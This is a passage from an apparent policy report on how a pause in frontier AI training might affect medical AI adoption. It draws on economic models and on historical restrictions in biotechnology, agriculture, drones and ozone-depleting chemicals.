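Legal uncertainty can also reach medical companies through their suppliers. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) reports Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo's finding that patenting on medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability. The companies facing this risk included suppliers of general-purpose plastics, for whom implants were a small market. A law that made the developer of a general-purpose model liable for its customers' medical products could have a similar effect, even if the law did not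 mention medicine.

Investment can depend on how strict rules are, as well as how clear they are. In *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers (2023) compared established types of medical device whose FDA requirements had been loosened with types whose requirements had not. Innovation increased most among small firms and those with little experience of regulation. Rogers found that new firms entered at a 72% higher rate after one form of loosening and at seven times the rate after another. Companies already knew the old rules for these products, so they were probably responding to lighter rules rather than clearer ones. A pause that led to clear but much stricter rules for medical AI could therefore reduce investment.

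### The wind-power tax credit

American wind power offers a more dramatic example of unsettled policy. Since 1992 a federal tax credit has paid wind farms for each unit of electricity they generate in their first ten years. Congress usually renewed it for only a year or two at a time and sometimes let it lapse. Until 2013, a wind farm had to be running before the deadline to qualify. New capacity in megawatts, rounded, followed the deadlines closely:

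| Credit due to expire | New capacity that year | New capacity the next year | What Congress did |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1999 | 660 | 70 | Renewed it in December 1999 |
| December 2001 | 1,700 | 410 | Renewed it in March 2002 |
| December 2003 | 1,700 | 400 | Renewed it in October 2004 |
| December 2012 | 13,100 | 1,100 | Renewed it in January 2013 |

Losing the subsidy cannot fully explain these falls, because the credit was in force throughout 2000 and for almost all of 2013, two of the worst years. Developers had rushed to finish wind farms before each deadline and had started few new ones, because they did not know whether Congress would renew the credit. A wind farm takes more than a few months to plan and build, so a late renewal could not prevent a fall the following year. In 2010 the researcher Merrill Jones Barradale concluded that uncertainty over renewal caused the slumps, largely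 because it kept developers and electricity companies from agreeing on prices.

Part of each slump occurred because developers had hurried to finish projects that would otherwise have opened later. Stokey (2016), in *Wait-and-see*, models the opposite pattern, in which firms facing a single possible tax change stop investing until they know the outcome. They then carry out the projects they had shelved, which produces a temporary boom. A pause could have a similar effect on applied AI if it ended with a clear decision. But if legislators had to renew it every year, they might create repeated deadlines like those for wind power. Medical AI would probably react less strongly, because few of its rules are worth as much to a developer as this credit was to a wind farm.

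### Waiting for a better version

Buyers can also delay because they expect the technology to improve. The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg argued in 1976 that such expectations are an important and neglected influence on when firms adopt an innovation, in an essay that later appeared in a book as *On technological expectations* (1983). David, in *Technology Diffusion, Public Policy, and Industrial Competitiveness*, argues that governments can delay adoption by promising faster innovation, because firms fear that the first version will soon be obsolete. Weiss (1994), in *The Effects of Expectations on Technology Adoption*, found empirical support for Rosenberg's argument.

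Suppose a hospital can pay $300,000 to install a tool that saves it $100,000 a year, or wait a year and pay the same price for a better version that saves $160,000 a year. Ignoring discounting, buying now would leave the hospital $200,000 ahead after five years. Waiting would leave it $340,000 ahead, even with only four years of use. If a pause stopped the better version from appearing, the hospital should buy now. The pause would then bring the purchase forward by a year but leave the hospital $140,000 worse off.

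*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026), a paper by a venture investor, models a company that can deploy AI now, run a pilot or wait. In this model, expected progress discourages full deployment most when a system installed today would gain little from later improvements. The hospital in the example should buy now, even without a pause, if it could later get at least about 60% of the improvement by swapping the AI model inside the tool it buys.

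Tewari also finds that rapid progress can increase experimentation. A pilot is worth running if what the staff learn is worth more than the pilot costs, and the hospital can still wait for next year's model before committing. If Tewari is right, a pause might mainly turn pilots into full deployments. That would help a hospital that had finished its testing, but not one whose pilot had failed.

### Are buyers of AI waiting?

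Some businesses show signs of this behaviour. In February 2026 Isabelle Bousquette of the *Wall Street Journal* reported that large companies were taking longer to evaluate AI products, and that the pace of innovation was making them wary of commitments (reposted in Low 2026). According to Digital Today, which also covered the story, a start-up selling AI for customer service typically took about 180 days to complete a sale, compared with 60 to 90 days the year before. Constellation Research's *Here's what we learned about AI projects from enterprise buyers so far* describes buyers in the first half of 2026 who wanted to keep their options open because products and suppliers were changing quickly.

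Tewari cites broader evidence from Gandhi and colleagues, who found that firms whose employees' work was more exposed to generative AI reduced investment after a widely used AI assistant launched in late 2022. They attribute the fall to uncertainty and the option to wait. But the fall was in investment of all kinds, so it does not show that firms were postponing purchases of AI in particular.

Companies may also be cautious because earlier AI projects disappointed them. Digital Today also reports that many companies had rushed into AI projects the year before and learned expensive lessons. Forrester's *Predictions 2026* forecast that businesses would postpone a quarter of their planned AI spending until 2027 because they were getting too little value from it. Better models might make such companies buy sooner. In the survey behind a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise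 AI arms race*, 54% of respondents said that reasoning models had accelerated their adoption of language models, citing accuracy and easier integration among the reasons. The investment firm a16z profits when companies adopt AI, but its finding suggests that new models give some buyers a reason to start.

Hospitals are often waiting for Epic to build its own AI tools, which fit into the record systems it already supplies. Fierce Healthcare's *The AI boom could boost Epic's position, health system execs say* describes a 2026 survey of 112 leaders of health systems that use Epic. Of these, 91% had complete or significant confidence that Epic would match the best outside products, and many seemed willing to wait for it to do so. HIT Consultant, a trade publication, reports that some hospitals using other companies' AI scribes also planned to switch when Epic's was ready. These buyers want better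 integration more than a more capable model, and Epic could keep working on integration during a halt to frontier training.

Hospitals may also be growing less willing to wait. In 2025 Qventus, a company that sells AI to hospitals, asked their technology leaders whether they would wait 18 months for their health-record supplier to deliver an AI feature or install a proven alternative within three months. More than half would wait, according to Qventus' *Why 74% of Health System CIOs Are Done Waiting*. A year later only 22% would, according to HIT Consultant. Qventus benefits if hospitals stop waiting, so its figures warrant some caution. But *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026) found that nearly two-thirds of American hospitals using Epic had already adopted AI scribes or similar tools.

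Hospitals bought AI scribes even though frontier models were improving quickly throughout this period, so a pause would probably lead few of them to buy scribes sooner. It could have more effect on purchases of expensive clinical systems that are hard to replace, because a hospital that buys one before the models improve would have to use an outdated system for longer.

### Adoption when harms are uncertain

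Governments face a similar choice about timing, because people may adopt AI widely before anyone discovers the harm it does. Two economic models differ widely on how fast adoption should be.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models an economy in which each industry can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one but may turn out to be disastrous. If it does, some industries will be unable to switch back. Society grows more confident that the technology is safe as time passes without a disaster, so the best policy in the model is to adopt it slowly at first, starting in the industries where harm would be smallest, and speed up later. Private firms adopt it too quickly because they do not bear all the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that a government could keep the technology out of the most dangerous industries for a time and leave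 the others free to use it.

Their illustration shows how slow adoption could be. It starts with a 20% chance that the technology is disastrous, in which case the disaster takes 20 years to appear on average. After 16 years without a disaster, the chance has fallen only to 10%. Full adoption takes about 40 years if output using the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, and nearly 60 if it grows by 3.8%. Faster growth justifies slower adoption because a more capable technology would also do more damage, and because a short delay matters less when the eventual benefits are so large.

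This result gives some support to advocates of a pause, because governments that limited how capable AI could become might be justified in letting more industries adopt it sooner. But Acemoglu and Lensman's result concerns what a government should allow, not what hospitals would buy. It also assumes that damage grows in step with capability, which is more plausible for a model that can attack computer systems than for one that reads mammograms.

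Gans changes a different one of Acemoglu and Lensman's assumptions, that society learns about harm at the same rate however many people use the technology. Gans assumes instead that people discover harm only through use, and that wider use makes discovery more likely. Early adoption then produces information about harm as well as ordinary benefits.

The difference is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose harmful AI does three units of damage for every unit of benefit, and society decides how much to adopt in each of two periods, giving the second 90% of the weight of the first. The best level of adoption in the first period in Gans's model is then:

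| Chance that AI is harmful | No way to learn | Use reveals harm, adoption reversible | Use reveals harm, adoption irreversible | Reliable tests reveal harm without use, adoption irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 100% | 100% | 59% | 0% |
| 35% | 0% | 100% | 46% | 0% |
| 45% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

At a 45% chance of harm, full adoption brings an expected loss of 0.35 units in the first period. But if AI proves safe, society can continue to use it, and that prospect is worth about 0.5 units. Adoption is therefore worthwhile as long as people can stop if they discover harm. In the last column, which comes closest to Acemoglu and Lensman's assumptions, society can learn whether AI is safe without taking the risk, so it should wait.

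The two papers therefore differ mainly on how people discover harm. Acemoglu and Lensman say they made their assumption largely for simplicity, and accept that early adoption might help society learn. Gans accepts that testing before release works well for products such as drugs, but thinks it works less well when harm depends on how people respond to a technology.

The harms of medical AI often become apparent only through use. The failings of Epic's sepsis tool emerged only once it was in hospitals, and the possible loss of skill among doctors who use AI in colonoscopies emerged only with routine use. A hospital can usually switch such tools off, so Gans's argument supports adopting them early and watching the results closely. The argument is much weaker for a frontier model that anyone can download, because nobody can recall the copies.

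The 2023 open letter's signatories asked for a pause in training, though Gans describes the letter as a call to pause adoption. A government could, without contradiction, slow the development of models whose release it could not reverse and encourage hospitals to use, and learn from, the models they already have.

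## Past research restrictions in biology and medicine

Since the 1970s, scientists or officials in the United States have restricted research in three promising fields of biology: recombinant DNA, gene therapy and human embryonic stem cells. These cases offer some evidence on whether a government can slow one kind of research without slowing its uses. In all three, restricting the research largely meant restricting its medical use. For example, a laboratory that could not clone a gene could not make a drug from it. Most designs for a frontier AI pause would not affect a model that reads mammograms, so a pause would probably do less direct harm to medicine than these cases suggest. They are a better guide to how investors, researchers and the public react to restrictions on a new technology.

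### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) traces alarm about it to 1971, when Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University, planned to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Another biologist warned Berg that the bacteria might escape and spread a cancer-causing gene, and the laboratory gave up the experiment. In 1973 Herbert Boyer, Stanley Cohen and John Morrow put frog DNA into *E. coli*, which copied it. This meant that bacteria might be able to make human hormones such as insulin, but the same method could also give them dangerous genes.

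In July 1974 Berg and other leading biologists published a letter asking scientists to postpone two kinds of experiment. One was giving bacteria resistance to antibiotics they could not already resist. The other was joining genes from animal viruses to plasmids, the small rings of DNA that carry genes into bacteria. The voluntary moratorium lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could go ahead with precautions, but that some experiments should still not be done.

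The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, turned this agreement into guidelines in mid-1976. It ranked laboratories from P1 to P4 by how securely they contained organisms, and allowed the riskiest permitted experiments only in P4 laboratories. Researchers could also use strains of bacteria that were unlikely to spread to people. The guidelines applied only to NIH-funded research, and Congress never extended them to private companies.

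Efforts to commercialize the research began before the rules were in place. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic method in November 1974, during the moratorium. Boyer and a young investor, Robert Swanson, founded Genentech in April 1976, shortly before the guidelines appeared. A venture capital firm soon invested $100,000, a sum small enough to risk on an unsettled technology.

The guidelines changed how Genentech worked. Cloning the natural human insulin gene required a P4 laboratory. To avoid needing one, Boyer hired chemists at a Californian hospital to build the gene from scratch. The strictest rules were meant for unknown fragments of animal and viral DNA, so they did not cover an artificial gene whose contents the chemists knew. One of the chemists, Arthur Riggs, later said that the controversy "actually influenced a change in the plan". In September 1978 the team's bacteria produced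 human insulin. After using a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified, a rival academic group at the University of California, San Francisco, eventually destroyed its results.

The NIH began to relax its guidelines late in 1978. The drug company Eli Lilly took over the development of Genentech's insulin, and the FDA approved it in October 1982, seven and a half years after Asilomar. No one can know whether the approval would have come earlier without the guidelines. Any delay probably did limited harm, because people with diabetes could already use insulin from pigs and cattle. Some scientists had expected precautions to do much more harm. At an earlier meeting on tumour viruses in 1973, Francis Black of Yale said that precautions would slow cancer research, and that the lives the research would save might justify five or ten deaths. Bostrom's calculation about superintelligence uses a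 similar comparison.

### Did the guidelines help the industry?

The Future of Life Institute has cited Asilomar as evidence that stepping back can speed progress. The best support for this comes from Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) recounts how the city council halted all recombinant DNA work for three months in the summer of 1976 and asked a panel of residents to assess the danger. The city then adopted rules stricter than the NIH's, including a ban on P4 experiments. David Baltimore, a Nobel prizewinner at MIT, complained that the city was forbidding research that the NIH allowed.

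Companies nevertheless came to prefer Cambridge to its neighbours. When Biogen was looking for an American site in 1980, one of its executives said that Cambridge had already been through its dispute over recombinant DNA, while the surrounding towns remained uncertain. Another company, the Genetics Institute, first chose neighbouring Somerville, which had no rules, but 200 residents came to discuss the laboratory and the city seemed ready to consider a ban. The company then faced months of protest in Boston, and in 1982 it moved to Cambridge.

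Biogen accepted inspections, health monitoring and fees. But it would not accept a full review of its permit every year, because it was about to spend millions of dollars on a building that the city could then close. The council agreed to an annual inspection instead. By 2024, ninety communities around Boston had similar rules, and the area had the world's densest cluster of biotechnology companies.

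This is good evidence that investors can prefer a strict, settled rule to no rule and a worried public. But Biogen also wanted to be near Harvard and MIT, and companies in California looked for places without local rules. Genentech chose industrial South San Francisco partly to avoid towns that might regulate it, and it prospered too. The scientists' own warnings had also started much of the public worry that the Cambridge rules settled. The national guidelines therefore mostly did not stop the industry from growing, and some local rules helped it by ending a dispute that the moratorium had made famous.

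Like the recent calls to pace frontier AI, the moratorium began with warnings from the people doing the research, before any accident. It was much smaller than a frontier pause, covering two kinds of experiment in a few university laboratories. The NIH could enforce its guidelines by withholding grants, which would have little effect on a frontier AI company. The Cambridge rules also covered the tanks in which Biogen would grow its bacteria, which helped make the medical product itself acceptable. A limit on training frontier models, by contrast, would not show whether a hospital's diagnostic software was safe.

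### Gene therapy

Gene therapy treats disease by putting a working gene into a patient's cells, usually inside a modified virus called a vector. In September 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old with a mild form of an inherited liver disorder, joined a safety trial at the University of Pennsylvania. The vector, a modified cold virus, set off a severe immune reaction, and he died four days after receiving it. Distillations' *The Death of Jesse Gelsinger, 20 Years Later* (2019) reports that investigators found the researchers had not told Gelsinger about earlier patients' side effects or about two monkeys that died after high doses, and that his liver was arguably too weak for him to take part. James Wilson, who directed the institute, had a stake in the company that owned the technology.

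Halim reported in *Gene Therapy Institute Faces Uphill Battle* that the FDA suspended all eight of the institute's gene therapy trials on 21 January 2000. The university eventually closed the programme. Trials elsewhere could continue, but with closer monitoring, more inspections and a new system for reporting serious side effects. The authorities had reason to act, because in the seven years before Gelsinger's death, researchers had promptly reported only 39 of the 691 cases in which volunteers in gene therapy experiments died or fell ill.

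The FDA imposed a wider halt in January 2003, stopping all trials that used a different kind of virus in blood stem cells. It had learned of a second case of leukaemia among children treated with such a virus for X-SCID, an inherited disease that leaves them with almost no working immune system. The treatment worked, but 5 of 20 patients eventually developed leukaemia, according to *Gene Therapy for Retinal Degenerative Diseases*. The virus had inserted the new gene beside one that can cause cancer. *DNA as Therapeutics; an Update* reports that the FDA eased the halt in April, after its advisers had discussed how trials for life-threatening diseases could proceed safely.

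The formal halts covered one institute or lasted about three months, but gene therapy's decline was much larger and longer. WIRED (2013) reports 91 FDA-approved American trials in 1999 and 34 trials under way two years later. Because these figures measure different things, the size of the fall is uncertain. Investors also withdrew, though the collapse of technology shares in 2000 would have driven some of them away regardless. Jennifer Doudna, who later helped develop CRISPR gene editing, told Distillations that gene therapy mostly disappeared "for at least a decade" and that scientists avoided the term in grant applications.

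### Regulation or immature methods?

Regulation probably explains only a small part of that lost decade. The vectors were no safer when the FDA eased its halt in 2003. *20 Years of Legislation* dates safer vectors from 2007 and lists later successful trials for inherited blindness, haemophilia and leukaemia. Wilson's team came to doubt that anyone could make the type of virus given to Gelsinger safe enough for patients, so allowing the Pennsylvania trials to continue would probably not have produced a treatment sooner. In 2009 Wilson blamed the field's "hyperaccelerated transition to the clinic" in the 1990s, when hope and eager investors had pushed it into trials before the science was ready.

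In gene therapy, the loss of funding did more lasting harm than the halts. *Gene Therapy Leaves a Vicious Cycle* lists patchy regulation among the field's problems, alongside immune reactions and cancer, and describes a sharp fall in grants for basic research and for making vectors. That fall may well have delayed the safer methods the field needed.

Wilson continued his research with a grant from the drug company SmithKline Beecham. Before Gelsinger's death, he had set aside a gentler family of viruses because they delivered genes less efficiently. He then searched for better ones, and by 2005 his team had found about 300. One was a hundred times more efficient in the liver than an earlier type. Wilson gave the viruses to other researchers, some of whom used them in trials. Gelsinger's death therefore pushed at least one leading laboratory toward safer methods, although no one can say how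 soon someone would have found them otherwise.

Europe approved its first gene therapy, Glybera, in 2012. Its maker let the authorisation lapse five years later, partly because of manufacturing costs. The FDA approved its first gene therapy, a leukaemia treatment called Kymriah, in August 2017, almost 18 years after Gelsinger's death. Patients with inherited diseases waited a long time, but for much of that period researchers had no safe treatment to give them.

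A frontier AI pause would differ from these halts because its supporters want it before a disaster happens. They could cite gene therapy as a reason to act early, because one badly run trial damaged the field more than any rule did. A disaster caused by a frontier model might similarly turn patients and investors against medical AI. But this assumes that people would blame mammogram software for the behaviour of an unrelated AI agent. The link was stronger in gene therapy, where many treatments relied on similar viruses, so a failure in one trial was a good reason to worry about others.

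### Embryonic stem cells

Embryonic stem cells can develop into any type of cell in the body, which makes them attractive for repairing damaged organs. James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin first isolated human ones in 1998. Obtaining them usually destroys an embryo, and many Americans objected to this on moral grounds. In August 2001 President George W. Bush allowed federal funding for research on cell lines that already existed, but not for creating or studying new ones. Scientists could still use private or state money for new lines if they kept that work separate from federally funded work. President Barack Obama lifted the limit in March 2009.

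Bush's decision allowed the first federal grants for embryonic stem cell research. But the NIH had begun inviting proposals under President Clinton, and many scientists had hoped for broader support. Most of the approved cell lines were also contaminated with mouse cells, so few were suitable for treating people. In The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads*, Fred Gage, a researcher at the Salk Institute in California, said he was limiting his work on embryonic stem cells because raising private money and running a separate laboratory took so much time.

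Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, measured the policy's effect on research. They took 16 important papers on human embryonic stem cells from before the policy and counted how many later papers by American and by foreign authors cited them each year. The American share could have fallen only because science was growing faster elsewhere, so they did the same for 51 papers on RNA interference, a method of switching genes off. American scientists had also pioneered this method in 1998, and the policy did not affect it.

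An invented example shows how the comparison works. Suppose American and foreign scientists at first publish equally in both fields. American output then falls to 90% of foreign output in RNA interference and to 45% in stem cells. Since 45% is half of 90%, the estimated effect is a fall of one half. The actual results were:

| Period | Estimated fall in US stem cell research, relative to foreign research |
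|---|---|
| 2001 | 51% |
| 2002–2003 | 59% |
| 2004–2007 | 29% |

By 2007 alone, there was no longer a clear difference between American and foreign output.

Most of the decline in 2001 probably had an earlier cause than Bush's policy, because he announced it in August and research in this field takes about six months to a year to reach publication. The most likely cause is uncertainty about the rules. The 2000 presidential election had left funding uncertain, and the new administration then put the NIH's proposals on hold. Furman and colleagues accept that they cannot separate the effect of the policy from that of the uncertainty around it. Because waiting has option value, we would expect some decline before the decision. But scientists could not simply resume once they knew the rules, because the rules were restrictive.

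The recovery was uneven. Scientists at rich universities or with foreign partners could get round the limit, but many others could not. The 25 leading American universities almost caught up after 2003, while other institutions recovered less fully. Harvard founded a stem cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. Americans' output of papers with foreign colleagues suffered only in 2001. State governments promised large sums, including $3 billion in California, but most of that money arrived too late to explain the start of the recovery.

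### Companies and neighbouring research

The limit did not apply to companies, but they seem to have reacted to it too. American companies began laboratory or clinical testing of 26 new cell therapies in 2002 and 10 in 2005, while foreign companies went from 5 to 24, according to *Public Research, Technology Licensing, and IP Commercialization* (Huang and Jong, 2014). By 2006 American companies were ahead again. Simcha Jong told Leiden University (2019) that companies consider the climate for public research funding when they decide where to invest.

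These numbers are small, and they cover every kind of cell therapy. Embryonic stem cells were a minor part of the field, so other causes may have contributed to the fall. Huang and Jong also found that 92% of American projects begun between 2001 and 2003 failed, compared with 85% of foreign ones. Earlier American projects had failed slightly less often than foreign ones. But only 79 projects began in those three years, and the difference was clearly statistically significant in only one of three models.

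The American share of new papers on adult and animal stem cells fell from 2003, even though restrictions on embryonic stem cell research could have freed people and money for this work. Many laboratories used several kinds of stem cell, so switching was easy, and Furman and colleagues thought that some scientists had probably switched. The number of company projects across cell therapy also fell. These declines are evidence against the idea that a frontier pause would push resources into applied AI, but the evidence is weak, partly because Bush's policy withheld public money from new stem cell lines without requiring anyone to spend it on something else.

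Neither study measured patients' health. No embryonic stem cell treatment was ready for patients in 2001, and the first clinical trial came in about 2009.

The stem cell limit most resembles a frontier pause that the United States adopts alone. Companies worldwide started 31 cell therapy projects in 2002 and 34 in 2005, so the American decline did not mean fewer projects overall. American companies lost ground, but patients could in principle benefit wherever the research took place. Unlike the limit, a frontier pause would bind private companies, so donors could not make up for it as they did at Harvard. A pause would also leave hospitals with useful existing models, whereas most of the stem cell lines that Bush approved were unsuitable for treatment.

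### Uses already in reach

The restrictions did little to hinder human insulin, the clearest example of a treatment within reach when they began. Genentech found a way to avoid the strictest guidelines less than a year after the NIH issued them. The treatment for X-SCID was a harder case, because it had restored children's immune systems but also given some of them cancer. Either a long halt or no halt could have led to deaths. The FDA limited the harm by restricting only one class of virus and easing the halt within months. Embryonic stem cells were further from use in patients, so Bush's limit mainly hindered research that might have led to treatments later.

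None of the restrictions clearly brought a treatment to patients sooner. Cambridge is the best case for a benefit, because the city made rules for the companies' own laboratories and factories. By analogy, applied AI would gain most from clear rules on medical products themselves.

In gene therapy and cell therapy, the losses extended well beyond the research that officials had restricted. The same could happen to applied AI if investors took a frontier pause as a sign that governments would soon restrict AI in general. But companies that sell AI scribes or mammogram software can show investors that hospitals already pay for their products. No American company was selling an approved gene therapy in 1999 or an embryonic stem cell treatment in 2001, so investors in those fields had to rely on forecasts, which a death or a change of policy could quickly undermine.

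## Rules and adoption in four other technologies

When American officials restricted gene therapy and stem cell research, they also restricted the treatments that depended on that research. Four cases from outside medicine show more clearly how rules affect products. The European Union stopped approving genetically modified crops while it wrote stricter laws. The United States replaced case-by-case permission for commercial drones with a general rule. An international treaty phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, so companies had to find substitutes. California licensed driverless taxis and later barred them from freeways.

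### Genetically modified crops in Europe

Some supporters of a pause want to give governments time to write rules. The European Union (EU) tried something similar with genetically modified (GM) crops, whose genes scientists alter, often so that the plants survive weedkiller or resist insects. The EU approved no new GM crops for sale after October 1998. In June 1999 ministers from Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg said they would block approvals until the EU had a stricter law that covered labelling and tracing as well as safety. The main law took effect in October 2002, and the rules on labelling and tracing took effect in April 2004. Approvals resumed in May 2004, when the EU allowed imports of a type of GM sweetcorn.

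Research shrank during the halt, even though the halt did not forbid it. Companies and universities had to notify the authorities before they grew a GM crop in an experimental field. Lheureux and Menrad (2004), in *A decade of European field trials with genetically modified plants*, counted 1,687 notifications from 1991 to 2001. The annual number fell from about 250 in 1998 to 61 in 2001. The United States saw no comparable fall. A field trial is an expensive step toward selling a crop, so companies had little reason to run one in Europe while nobody could get approval. Small companies cut back their research and large ones moved theirs abroad.

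Times Higher Education's *EU sees marked decrease in GM crop field trials* (2003) reports that a survey for the European Commission attributed the decline in trials mainly to the unclear legal situation. But only about 22% of respondents gave legal uncertainty as their main reason for cancelling projects, so it probably doesn't fully explain the decline.

Some medical research may have suffered too. Scientists can modify plants to produce antibodies and other medicines, and 11% of European laboratory projects on GM plants had this aim. Yet Lheureux and Menrad found only 16 European field trials of such plants in 11 years, while American officials issued 198 permits for them over roughly the same period. The two systems count trials differently, but hardly enough to explain the gap.

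Clearer rules did not bring the crops back. A Commission report found that in most member countries the number of trials kept falling steeply even after the EU passed its new law in 2001, according to GMWatch's *New EU rules fail to halt fall in GM research* (2004). Companies complained to the Commission that activists used published locations to find trials and destroy them, as a summary by the European Parliament records. Commercial planting grew for some years but remained tiny:

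| Year | GM crops in the EU (hectares) | GM crops worldwide (hectares) |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 25,000 | 58.7 million |
| 2013 | 148,000 | 175 million |
| 2019 | 112,000 | 190 million |

Almost all of the European crop was insect-resistant maize in Spain, where caterpillars do serious damage to ordinary maize. By 2013 farmers were growing only one variety, MON 810, which the EU had approved in 1998, before the halt.

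The German chemical company BASF waited for the new rules before selling Amflora, a potato it had modified to produce better starch for making paper. It applied for approval in 1996, and the EU granted it in 2010. Farmers planted at most a few hundred hectares. In 2012 BASF stopped selling the potato and moved its plant biotechnology business to the United States because too few European consumers, farmers and politicians accepted the technology. An EU court annulled the approval on procedural grounds in 2013.

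Pressure from abroad had little effect on planting either. The United States, Canada and Argentina took the EU to the World Trade Organization in 2003. A panel ruled in September 2006 that the EU had operated an unofficial moratorium from June 1999 to August 2003 that caused "undue delay" in approvals. It also found that six member countries had imposed nine bans without adequately assessing the risks. The panel did not decide whether GM crops were safe, and it had no power to make farmers plant them or shops sell them.

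The new rules specified which studies companies had to submit, but companies still could not predict whether governments would approve a crop. Member countries voted on each crop and rarely reached the required majority. In 2015 the EU let each country ban cultivation for reasons other than safety, such as land use or farm policy. Seventeen of the 28 members banned it throughout their territory.

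Public hostility was already strong when the halt began. Europeans had recently learned that beef from cattle with "mad cow disease" could kill people, after years of official reassurance, and many no longer trusted regulators on food. So the halt was probably as much a result of public rejection as a cause of it. Medical AI might do better after a halt, because people tend to judge medical technology more favorably. Lheureux and Menrad cite a 2002 survey in which Europeans widely rejected GM plants but strongly supported medical biotechnology. Europeans also accept GM crops they do not notice. Their farmers feed animals large amounts of imported GM soya, and the EU does not require a label on the resulting meat and milk.

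The EU is loosening its GM law for some newer crops. In 2018 its highest court ruled that the law also covered plants made by gene editing, which can change a plant's own genes without adding any from another species. In December 2025 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member countries agreed to exempt edited plants that conventional breeding could also have produced. The exemption takes effect two years after the new law enters into force, so the older rules still covered these plants in 2026. Those rules will continue to cover crops with genes from unrelated species.

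### Commercial drones in the United States

American drone businesses grew quickly once they had a general rule, but that rule was also more lenient than the earlier ones. Until August 2016 a business needed an individual exemption from rules that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had written for aircraft with people on board. Know Before You Fly, a drone safety campaign, describes the exemption as the only way around those rules. The FAA granted the first exemptions in September 2014 to six companies that wanted to film for cinema and television, according to a study from Bard College. *One year of 333 commercial RPAS exemptions* (Mortimer, 2015) notes that applicants needed a private pilot's licence. The FAA was due to finish full rules by the end of September 2015 but missed the deadline.

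The general rule, Part 107, took effect on 29 August 2016. It allowed businesses to fly drones weighing less than 55 pounds (25 kilograms) in daylight, generally below 400 feet and within the pilot's sight. New pilots only had to pass a written test and a background check, and 92% of candidates passed the test in the first year.

The FAA's *Section 333 Authorizations Granted* lists 5,541 exemptions under the old system. About two months after Part 107 took effect, the FAA had certified more than 18,000 drone pilots, according to AOPA's *Thousands of drone pilots certified*. The trade publication Unmanned Airspace reports nearly 60,000 pilots and 79,131 registered commercial drones a year after the rule took effect. By July 2018, the FAA had certified more than 100,000 pilots (General Aviation News, *More than 100,000 remote pilot certificates issued*, 2018).

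These figures overstate the growth. An exemption usually covered a business, while a certificate covers one person, so a company with ten pilots would count once under the old system and ten times under the new one. Some of the new pilots had surely been flying illegally before. Drones were also getting cheaper and better, but that cannot explain why so many people got certificates within weeks of the new rule.

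Waivers help to separate the effect of clear rules from the effect of lenient ones. Part 107 was just as clear about what businesses needed special permission to do, including flying at night, over people or beyond the pilot's sight, yet these activities stayed uncommon. In roughly the first two years, the FAA granted about 2,000 waivers, 92% of them for night flights, according to *Drone Pilots Eager to Fly Beyond the Restrictions of Part 107*. The FAA turned down 73% of requests for waivers from the operating rules. Businesses therefore seem to have responded mainly to permission rather than to clear rules, although poor guidance also held some of them back. The GAO, Congress's auditor, found that the FAA had still not clearly explained how it reviewed requests.

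Since April 2021 drone pilots have been able to fly at night without a waiver if they have the right training and lights. Rules for flights beyond the pilot's sight, which matter most for delivering medicines and inspecting long power lines, have taken much longer. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains that these flights generally still need individual permission. The FAA proposed a general rule for them, Part 108, in August 2025, but missed a presidential deadline of 1 February 2026. According to DroneXL (2026), this was largely because of a dispute over whether a drone or a crewed aircraft should give way at low altitude. The FAA sent its final version of the rule to the White House for review in July 2026 (Harrison, 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*).

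In the meantime, some companies went abroad. Zipline, based in California, began delivering blood to Rwandan hospitals by drone in October 2016, less than two months after Part 107 took effect in the United States. Rwanda's government wanted the service and permitted long flights.

The FAA wrote Part 107 without a pause in the technology, while drone makers kept releasing better models. It could do this because the rule depends mainly on a drone's weight and on where and how people fly it. A health regulator could similarly write rules for what a medical tool does, such as reading scans without a radiologist, and apply them to each new version. This would be harder for a general-purpose model, because its users keep finding new uses for it.

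### Ozone-depleting chemicals

The 1987 Montreal Protocol is the best precedent for the claim that restricting one branch of a technology pushes effort into another. It restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), cheap, stable chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators, foams and aerosols and to clean electronics. In the 1970s scientists had warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. The original agreement required only a 50% cut by 1998, but governments agreed on a complete ban in amendments in 1990 and 1992. Within a decade of the treaty, CFC production and use had fallen by more than 80%.

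Some historians and economists argue that the treaty succeeded because companies already had substitutes. Dugoua (2023) tested this in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* by counting American patents and scientific articles that mentioned 14 possible substitutes. Chemists had known of such molecules for decades, but companies still had to learn how to make them cheaply, check whether they were toxic and redesign equipment to use them. Manufacturers had begun this work in the late 1970s and dropped it around 1981, because the substitutes would have cost two to five times as much as CFCs and new regulation looked unlikely.

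Companies may simply have been patenting more of everything after 1987, so Dugoua compared the substitutes with 28 other industrial chemicals that were unrelated to ozone and had followed a similar trend before the treaty. Before 1987 the average substitute appeared in 5.4 new patents a year. From 1988 to 1992 it appeared in about 21 more a year than expected from the comparison, an increase of almost 400%. The increase in articles was more than 500%.

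Many patents mention several substitutes, so this method can count the same patent more than once. Dugoua's second method treated all 14 substitutes as one and compared them with a weighted blend of other chemicals. It gave smaller but still large increases of 135% for patents and 177% for articles, which are probably the safer estimates.

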